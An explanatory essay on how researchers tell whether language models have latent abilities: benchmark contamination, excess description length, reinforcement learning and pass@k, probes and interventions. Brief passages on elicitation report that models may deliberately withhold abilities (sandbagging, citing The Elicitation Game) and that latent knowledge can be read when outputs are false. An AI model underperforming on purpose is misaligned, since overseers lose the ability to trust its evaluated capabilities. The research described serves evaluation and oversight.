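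Researchers can also write new test questions in case a model has memorised the old ones. In 2024, a team at the company Scale AI wrote school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark that had been on the web for years. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had been trained on some of those questions. A model that goes from 80% to 74% on new questions had an inflated score, but it can clearly do most of the mathematics.

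Even without a shortcut or the exact questions to rely on, a model can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, their average failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for producing or editing them, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

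Mancoridis and colleagues call this appearance of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, the same exam isn't valid for them, even if they have never seen the questions.

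Finding a rhyming word may make extra demands, especially on a system that receives text as tokens and never hears it. This could explain the failure on the poem, but it seems a less plausible explanation for failures to recognise an example of a psychological bias. The Potemkin results also reverse the pattern found on grammar. Llama 3's probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence much more often than its answers did, while GPT-4o described the rhyme scheme better than it could follow it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a sound indemnity clause therefore needs to see it write some, as well as explain what such a clause is for.

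### What a failed search can show

Shigemura's 300 answers illustrate why failures are hard to interpret. With no successes in 300 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from zero to about 1.2%. This is strong evidence of a low success rate on prompts like the ones in the experiment, but it implied nothing about a direct request, which succeeded at least 80% of the time. More attempts with the same prompts would have narrowed the interval without helping anyone discover that a direct request usually worked.

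For the same reason, testing a finite number of conditions cannot prove that an ability is absent. Researchers could generalise from a random sample of conditions to the population it came from, but the prompts, tools and budgets they try are the ones that occur to them, not a random sample of all possible ones.

A failure is more informative if the questions have solutions, the model can do simpler versions of the task in the same format, its results have stopped improving with larger budgets, and the evaluators have tried the methods that worked on similar models. A single attempt with one prompt and a tight token limit meets almost none of these conditions.

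Searching through many prompts can also produce false successes. Suppose a model guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. The chance that it gets at least 17 right is about 0.13%. But if an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and the guesses are independent each time, there is about a 72% chance that at least one prompt will reach that score. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

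A model may have abilities that no practical prompt, tool or budget will bring out, perhaps because it learned in training to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. Researchers have to change the model itself to look for those abilities.

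## Experiments that train the model further

An engineer who says that a model would write good contracts after more training is making a claim about how the model would respond to training. If fine-tuning raises the model's score on a set of contract questions from 10% to 90%, the engineer was right about that model and that training. But the training may have either created the ability to draft contracts or revealed one the model already had.

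People who assess risks need to know whether training brought out a latent ability or taught the model a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a model something new takes more information. A model may also withhold an ability. Light training has often recovered withheld abilities in experiments such as those in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025).

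### Why accuracy before and after can't settle it

Suppose two models both score 10% on the contract questions. The first was pretrained on thousands of contracts but answers most questions by advising the user to see a lawyer. The second had no contracts in its training data. After fine-tuning on 5,000 good clauses, both score 90%. The fine-tuning revealed an ability in the first model and created it in the second, even though their scores were the same before and after.

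The speed of improvement is a better guide, as it was with Tolman and Honzik's rats. If the model previously trained on contracts needs only five examples to reach 90% and the other needs thousands, that is good evidence that they started with different knowledge.

The number of examples is a crude measure, however, because one example might be a single word and another a forty-page lease, and some contain nothing new to the model. The Codex paper's definition is also imprecise. It counts an ability as latent if far less data than pretraining used can bring it out, but doesn't specify how much less. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much information a model takes from its training examples.

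### Excess description length

The measure starts from the probability p that the model gives to the right answer, or label, of a training example. The label counts as −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if the probability was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and zero if the model was certain of the label.

As training goes through the examples, the researcher records what each label costs just before the model learns from it. When training is over, the researcher measures the average cost of a label on new test questions, which is the final test loss. The excess description length, or EDL, is

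EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th label, n is the number of training examples and L is the final test loss.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels, and both have the questions and identical copies of the untrained model. Alice encodes the first label using the model's probabilities, so that a likely label takes few bits. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they go on to the next. The message is ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ bits long, and at the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent its parameters. Encoding n new labels with the trained model would still take about n × L bits. The message length minus n × L is the amount of information from the message that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

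Two short runs show how the EDL is calculated. In a quick run of four examples, the losses on the labels are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits, so the EDL is 4.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits. In a slow run, the losses are 3, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final test loss is 1 bit, so the EDL is 10 − 4 × 1 = 6 bits. Both models began by giving the right answer a probability of 1/8. The model in the slow run absorbed more than twice as much information but ended up giving the right answer a probability of only 50%, compared with about 71% in the quick run.

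Totals like these depend on the task and the amount of data, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the EDL *per example* changes as the training set grows. The table shows this change for the two runs, under the simplifying assumption that a model stopped early would have had a test loss equal to its loss on the next label.

| Examples used | Quick run: EDL | Quick run: per example | Slow run: EDL | Slow run: per example |
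|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 6 | 1.5 |

In the quick run, one example was enough, and the later ones only lower the per-example average. When this average falls from the start, it indicates elicitation. In the slow run, the average rises overall, with a dip that is to be expected with so few examples. A rise like this early in training indicates teaching.

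An evaluator can easily miss the rise. If the slow run continued with every label taking 1 bit to encode, its EDL would stay at 6, and its EDL per example would be 0.6 after ten examples and 0.06 after a hundred. An evaluator who first measured at ten examples would see only a steady fall and would mistake teaching for elicitation.

### One example, ten clauses and the wording of an answer

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to illustrate where these patterns come from. They don't claim that real networks learn so simply.

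One of them shows how a single example can be enough. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can add may still be uncertain which kind of reply the user wants. If it assigns equal probability to eight kinds, one worked example provides the 3 bits needed to remove that uncertainty, much as in the quick run. A model that can't add would also learn which kind of reply to give, but would still get most sums wrong.

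They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits, which is true when the label is surprising. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then provides 10 bits, enough to identify the rule. But that answer would be very rare, and a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average. Their formal result is consistent with this limit, but they later suggest that the average can exceed it, which contradicts a basic theorem of information theory.

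Another toy model covers tasks with many separate parts. Suppose a model must know ten kinds of clause to draft a lease, and each training example shows one kind, picked at random. It takes about 29 examples on average for all ten to appear, since 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3. Early on, the loss is high on the training labels, but it is also high on the test questions because many of them involve clauses the model hasn't seen, so the two terms in the formula largely cancel. As the last few kinds of clause appear, the test loss drops and the EDL rises. Later examples mostly repeat what the model knows, so the EDL per example falls again.

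The format of the answers can disguise this pattern. If a test requires "The answer is 57" instead of just "57", a model will learn the phrase from a handful of examples whether or not it can add. EDL per example then starts high and falls, which looks like elicitation. If the model can't add, EDL per example will rise again later, as the model learns addition. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

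A low EDL can also be misread. If the labels are coin flips, each one takes 1 bit to encode and the final test loss is also 1 bit, so the EDL is zero even if the model has memorised every label. The EDL is also close to zero if the model could do the task well before training. If training teaches a rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on only 5% of test questions, the average reduction is just 0.05 bits, even though the rule might govern the one unusual clause on which a deal depends.

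The measure also depends on the training method. A different learning rate, for example, changes both the losses during training and the final loss, so comparisons between models should use the same method. The measure doesn't distinguish a real grasp of the task from a shortcut that works on the test questions. Donoway and colleagues developed it for training on right answers and have not extended it to reinforcement learning.

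### Measurements on real models

A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, tests the theory on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When an ability was latent, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of the model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

Donoway and colleagues preview some results from experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on simple stories. The per-example figure fell steadily in cases of elicitation and rose at first in cases of teaching. When they shuffled the labels at random, the EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

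In their most convincing experiment, they taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, before training it on a task that needed the skill. This switched the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With most models, nobody can be sure whether an ability was there before fine-tuning. Here the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves, so they could check that their measure classified the result correctly.

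Donoway and colleagues also restricted how many parameters the training could change. For elicitation, results fell below those of full fine-tuning once each trainable parameter had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits. For teaching, the limit was above 1 bit. With 10,000 trainable parameters, the limits are about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 bits for teaching. They treat these limits as observations that their theory doesn't yet explain.

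The number of parameters trained can serve as a measure of how much the training could have added. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap in performance. A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of text. A whole new skill seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so the model probably already had most of what it needed.

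*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a target score on a task. The program might supply training examples, changes to the parameters or a good prompt. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Models that had only been pretrained could reach strong performance, but often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to do so. After post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough.

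On this measure, how latent an ability is becomes a matter of degree. An ability is latent only in a very weak sense if it takes a gigabyte to bring out, and it is hardly hidden if a sentence is enough. The measure is better at showing that an ability is easy to bring out than that it is hard, because researchers can report only the shortest program they have found, and a shorter one may exist.

### A model that stopped at fifth grade

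Researchers can rarely say exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) chose the pretraining data themselves. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American elementary schools, up to Grade 5, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained another model of the same design on unfiltered pages. When they asked LittleLearner what Schrödinger's cat was, it answered "a cat with two faces".

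The filter let through about 2.5% of a separate collection of 6,000 passages above Grade 5, and the researchers found genuinely advanced ideas in only three of the passages it let through. To make the filter this strict, they accepted that it would also reject many elementary passages. It threw out around 60% or more of those on which they tested it.

Li and colleagues then gave both models further training, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Both improved at elementary mathematics. On problems above Grade 5, the unfiltered model improved considerably, while LittleLearner made only modest gains. LittleLearner did no better when the reinforcement learning included questions from higher grades than when it used elementary questions alone. Putting three worked examples in the prompt didn't help it above Grade 5 either.

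Because the two models had the same design and went through similar further training, the most likely explanation for the difference is their earlier training data. That supports the view that further training mostly draws on what a model has already learned. Even with 1,024 tries at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

However, larger versions of LittleLearner did somewhat better than smaller ones on problems from Grades 6 and 7, which still resemble elementary arithmetic, but not on those from Grade 8. LittleLearner was also better at dividing by numbers with several digits than by single-digit numbers, even though children learn single-digit division first. A school curriculum is therefore only a rough guide to which abilities are new for a model.

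The unfiltered model learned some algebra from its pretraining text, so LittleLearner could presumably still learn it from enough text of the same kind. Li and colleagues showed only that a particular treatment failed at the budgets they tried. A claim about what a model could become should therefore specify the treatment.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has greatly improved language models' results in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the code. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful answers more likely. In the basic version, nobody shows the model a solution, which raises the question of where its solutions come from.

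One way to find out is to give the base model, meaning the model before this training, many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k. If the base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An ordinary test with one attempt would almost always miss that the model can solve the problem.

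But lucky guesses also raise pass@k. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right each time, and a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁶) of being right at least once in 16 attempts. So a high pass@k is evidence of ability only if the answers are hard to guess or someone has checked the reasoning.

Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt but lower its score when it gets many attempts. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 95% of the time and B never. The average score on one attempt has risen from 16% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model is practically certain to solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B at least once, for an average of 93%, while the trained model averages 50%.

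Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics experiments compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same prompts, with no worked examples. The trained models solved clearly more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

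To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues ran similar comparisons on programming tasks, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck. They also read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest math problems that a model had solved. On GSM8K, the collection of school problems, the base model had solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, the count was five out of six, leaving out one ambiguous case.

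They also found that the base models assigned reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

This is strong evidence that much of the improvement in first-attempt success came from elicitation. It doesn't show the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve in general. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training with many turns of interaction with an environment, might achieve more.

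### How training can lose a solution

It may seem odd that rewarding right answers should make a model unable to find some of them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation based on how a popular training algorithm, GRPO, assigns credit. The algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group, using the formula

A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight, the right answer gets about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the right answer becomes more likely. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

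On hard problems, most groups of sampled answers contain no right answer. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the probability that a group of eight contains no right answer is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. Training on easier problems also keeps changing the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can stop producing a rare right answer before the algorithm has ever rewarded it.

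Zhou tested this by training a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three random seeds. As the explanation predicts, the model stopped solving problems after ordinary training that the base model had solved only rarely, roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time. Zhou also tried a modified method that first samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If none is right, the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of training it for reward. Models trained this way did better than ordinarily trained ones, both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

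So at least part of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed is an avoidable side effect of the method. But Zhou's modification only preserves what the base model could already do, and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can add anything.

### Attempts to go beyond the base model

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the correct solutions that all-wrong groups lack. They sorted problems by how many attempts the current model needed, up to 256. They chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond its reach, and obtained detailed solutions from a teacher. They trained the model on these solutions, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limits each time.

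They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a broader set of mathematics problems. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. After training with their method, the models could therefore solve some problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts.

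The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, however, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend a model's range. Measuring what the reinforcement learning added would require comparing these models with others that received only the solutions. It is also unclear whether the training taught the models new abilities. Twenty solutions a round is very little data, which suggests that the models nearly had the abilities already. But a detailed solution can run to thousands of tokens and contain far more information than a short label.

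In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, without supplying any correct solutions. Each training prompt paired a problem with a smaller model's wrong solution to a *different* problem. The test prompts contained no such drafts. Within 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 58.4% for the base model. On AIME 2026, the figures were 71.7% and 62.7%. Of the 60 problems across the two years, the trained model solved 13 that the base model did not, and the base model solved two that the trained model did not.

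These figures are hard to interpret because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, roughly as many as the base model did, and about 23% within 256. The base model also scored 64.2% on AIME 2025 with another prompt format, which would shrink the gain from 14.2 points to 8.4. The results also come from only 30 problems a year and two training runs.

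In Deng's own checks on the 2024 competition, four problems seemed to be ones that the base model could solve and the trained model couldn't, but none of the base model's right answers to them came with a valid solution. Some of the gains on the later competitions are too large to explain by random guessing. One problem went from 0% to 100%, which takes about ten or more right answers in 2,048 samples, while random guessing would produce about two. Someone would still have to read the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, to tell whether the trained model reached those answers by reasoning.

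### New skills made of old ones

A model might also gain a new ability by getting better at the steps involved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model is then about 70 times as likely to solve the problem, although its success rate on each step has only a little more than doubled.

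The researchers tested this idea with four invented systems of algebra, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems before. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 problems, each with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Training on single-operation problems enabled the models to solve longer problems that the base models had failed to solve.

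The product of the success rates for the steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the claim by Wang and colleagues that the steps "strictly" govern the result is too strong at the lower end of that range. In some cases, combining the steps may require more than doing each one well. Some skills also got worse, including some of the single steps, because the training maximised the average reward, which can rise even when results on a few problems get worse.

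Whether these longer problems require a *new* ability depends on the threshold used. Wang and colleagues count a model as lacking an ability if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, the highest rate reasonably compatible with 128 failures in a row, and as having it if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. By that standard, a model that goes from 0.24% to 17% has gained a new ability.

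A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so it would not reliably fail all 128, as Wang and colleagues suggest it would. In 1,024 attempts, the chance rises to about 92%. Given enough attempts, Yue and colleagues' test would show that the base model could already solve most such problems. The two groups could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the training had created anything new.

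Each standard suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to use the model today, and can check only eight answers, should agree with Wang and colleagues that the untrained model can't solve the problem. Someone who wants to know what the model could become has a reason to look at rare successes, since reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. For that purpose, pass@k at a large k is best understood as evidence about how much this kind of training can affect the model.

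If a base model succeeds once in 400 attempts and the trained model succeeds once in six, the success rates can't show whether training made an existing method more reliable or created a new one. To find out, researchers have to look at how abilities form during training and at what happens inside the network.

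## Evidence from training runs and from inside the network

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers then updates. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activations. An ability could therefore exist in the network without showing in the output. One part of the network might compute the right answer while later layers fail to use it, or the network might be able to do a task but not yet do it when prompted. If a capability is a computation inside the model, which is one of the views Anwar and colleagues describe, the model has the capability in both cases.

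To look for latent abilities, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact, such as the right answer to a question, from the model's activations. And they change the activations while the model is running to see how the output changes.

### Small blue circles

In the clearest controlled case, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a diffusion model to draw circles. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from random pixels. Each prompt was a short list of numbers giving the circle's colour and size. The training data contained 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, the model had to combine a size and a colour that never appeared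 together in training.

Park and colleagues describe the possible pictures as points in a "concept space", with one axis for colour and one for size. In their definition, a model has the capability to alter a property if it can start from any kind of picture it saw in training and produce the kind that differs only in that property. The definition doesn't specify how to get the model to do this, so an ordinary prompt is only one way to test for it.

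The model first learned whichever property affected the pixels more. If that was size, a request for a small blue circle produced something like a small red one. Later in training, the path of its pictures through concept space turned sharply towards the right combination, although the pictures were still wrong. Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine the properties at this point, but that ordinary prompts did not elicit this ability.

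They tested checkpoints from five training runs in two other ways. In the first, they added or subtracted the components inside the model that represent a particular colour or size. In the second, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, the models from some runs produced them almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never learned to.

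The intervention wasn't enough on its own to produce the circle, since the same intervention failed at earlier checkpoints. Park and colleagues also took the module that processes prompts from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. These hybrids began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other methods. It seems that the part of the network that draws was ready by then, but the model still had to learn to connect its prompts to it.

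The exaggerated prompts are the strongest evidence, because they change only the input and not the model. Without looking inside the model, Harding and Sharadin could say that it was able to draw small blue circles by step 6,000. The hybrids are weaker evidence about the model at that step, since they contain parameters it acquired later.

Park and colleagues found a larger gap with photographs of celebrities. Their model never learned to produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps, but interventions inside the network could produce them from around step 500,000. They propose that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently. This claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from synthetic pictures with two or three independent properties.

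### Parts that form before the ability

Later researchers have looked for similar gaps in language model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published many checkpoints. They have often found that part of an ability forms first, which is a weaker result than finding the whole ability.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Probes could extract the right answer from the activations at checkpoints where the models could not yet give it. On hard tasks, the activations also collapsed into a few dimensions and then spread out again before accuracy rose. On easy tasks, the models learned too quickly for any gap to show. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, this change happened about 49,000 steps before the model acquired logical deduction, but the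 test had only 26 questions.

Researchers understand the parts of the copying ability fairly well. Copying depends on attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. To continue a repeated sequence, a model can use one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds where the current token appeared before and what followed it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 had formed the first kind of head after 1 billion training tokens, when it showed no ability to copy, and that it could copy at the 21-billion-token checkpoint.

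*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) examines how models arrange numbers and months internally. Models tend to place the months on a circle, which should help them answer questions such as which month comes three months after March. In an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, this arrangement formed long before the model could answer such questions. Imposing a suitable arrangement on a model only while it was running didn't help. But when the researchers trained a small model with an extra incentive to arrange numbers in a helix, its accuracy on new sums, averaged over the training run, rose from 18% to 70%.

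This differs from the case of the blue circles, where changing the running model was enough. A good arrangement of numbers helps a model learn addition faster, so finding one is evidence that the model can benefit from training (the engineer's sense of "capability"), not that it can already add.

### Ten random starts

Some abilities depend on a model's random starting parameters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. In one test, they gave the model a sequence from 1 to 9, followed by the same sequence up to 8. They counted the ability as present if the model's most probable next token was 9.

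All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it faster on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size. So if one small model fails a test, that doesn't show that models of its size can't pass it, because another one trained from a different random start might.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Some researchers have argued that apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Baherwani and colleagues reply that the jump is visible in the probability itself, which can take any value between 0 and 1. However, a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be almost invisible on a graph of probabilities. In Billa's models, the *logarithm* of the probability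 passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a model's answers after a long period of gradual improvement.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jumps by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that attention was the bottleneck and the rest of the network was nearly ready. It doesn't show that the earlier model had the ability, because the copied patterns came from the later one.

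Each of these tests used a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task began to work at different points in training. There may therefore be no single step at which the model learned to copy. The tasks were also simple, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Grammar and false beliefs in OLMo 2

Larger models acquire different abilities at very different stages of training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 through its training. The 7-billion-parameter version passed 80% on a broad set of grammar tests within 25 billion training tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion before its scores on false-belief tasks stabilised above chance.

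In one of these tasks, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study without his seeing. The right answer for where Ed will look is the hall. In a matching true-belief version, Ed watches her move them, so the right answer is the study. The final sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the end of pretraining.

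| OLMo 2 model | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7B | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13B | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32B | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

With "thinks", the 13B model got 94% of the false-belief questions right, compared with 83% for people on false-belief questions overall. But it got only 19% right when Ed had watched the keys move. A model that named the old location whenever the text contained "thinks" would get similar results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that such models learned this pattern from ordinary text, where people often write "Ed thinks" when Ed is wrong.

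To test this explanation, the researchers measured the average difference between activations on "thinks" and "goes" questions in a version of the 7B model trained to follow instructions. Adding this difference while the model read a "goes" question improved its accuracy on false-belief questions and reduced it on true-belief ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the verb itself drives many of the answers. The figure of 300 billion tokens therefore marks when scores rose, not necessarily when the model began to understand other people's beliefs. The scores also remained erratic, and those on false-belief questions fell later in training.

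### What probes leave open

A typical probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the prediction is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the answer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the model may not use this information, which could be left over from earlier processing. An inaccurate probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

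The probe might also be computing the answer itself. The activations for "23 + 34" are bound to contain information about both numbers, so a powerful enough probe could learn to add them even if the model can't.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, check how much a probe can learn by itself. To test a probe that tells nouns from verbs, researchers give every word an arbitrary label, such as the result of a coin flip, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. A score of 95% on nouns and verbs is little evidence of what the model has learned if the probe also scores 90% on the arbitrary labels, but stronger evidence if it scores 55% on them.

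Control tasks still don't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers have to intervene to find out. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which researchers erase the information about a property from the activations and see whether the model's predictions change. They can also steer the model, as in the experiment on "thinks", or patch it by replacing activations with those from a run on another input.

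Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but patching those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding parts changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

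Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared probes with steering in six sizes of Pythia at eight training checkpoints. The probes were almost perfect by step 1,000 of 143,000, while the larger models' own outputs took most of training to distinguish right answers well. Xun then pushed the activations in the direction the probe used to read the answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, this had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. In four of the other five, it moved the output away from the right answer.

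These results should make researchers cautious about inferring that a model uses information because a probe can read it, but they don't show that the information had no effect. Xun tried only one simple kind of push at a single layer, and effects in the largest models would have been hard to separate from noise. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, so the probes may have succeeded that early partly because the answers were easy to read off the prompts.

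### Latent knowledge

Some researchers have tried to read what a model knows when its output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do this without telling the probe any right answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with each answer, and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. For the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the probe had to minimise

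(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. The method doesn't determine which side of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

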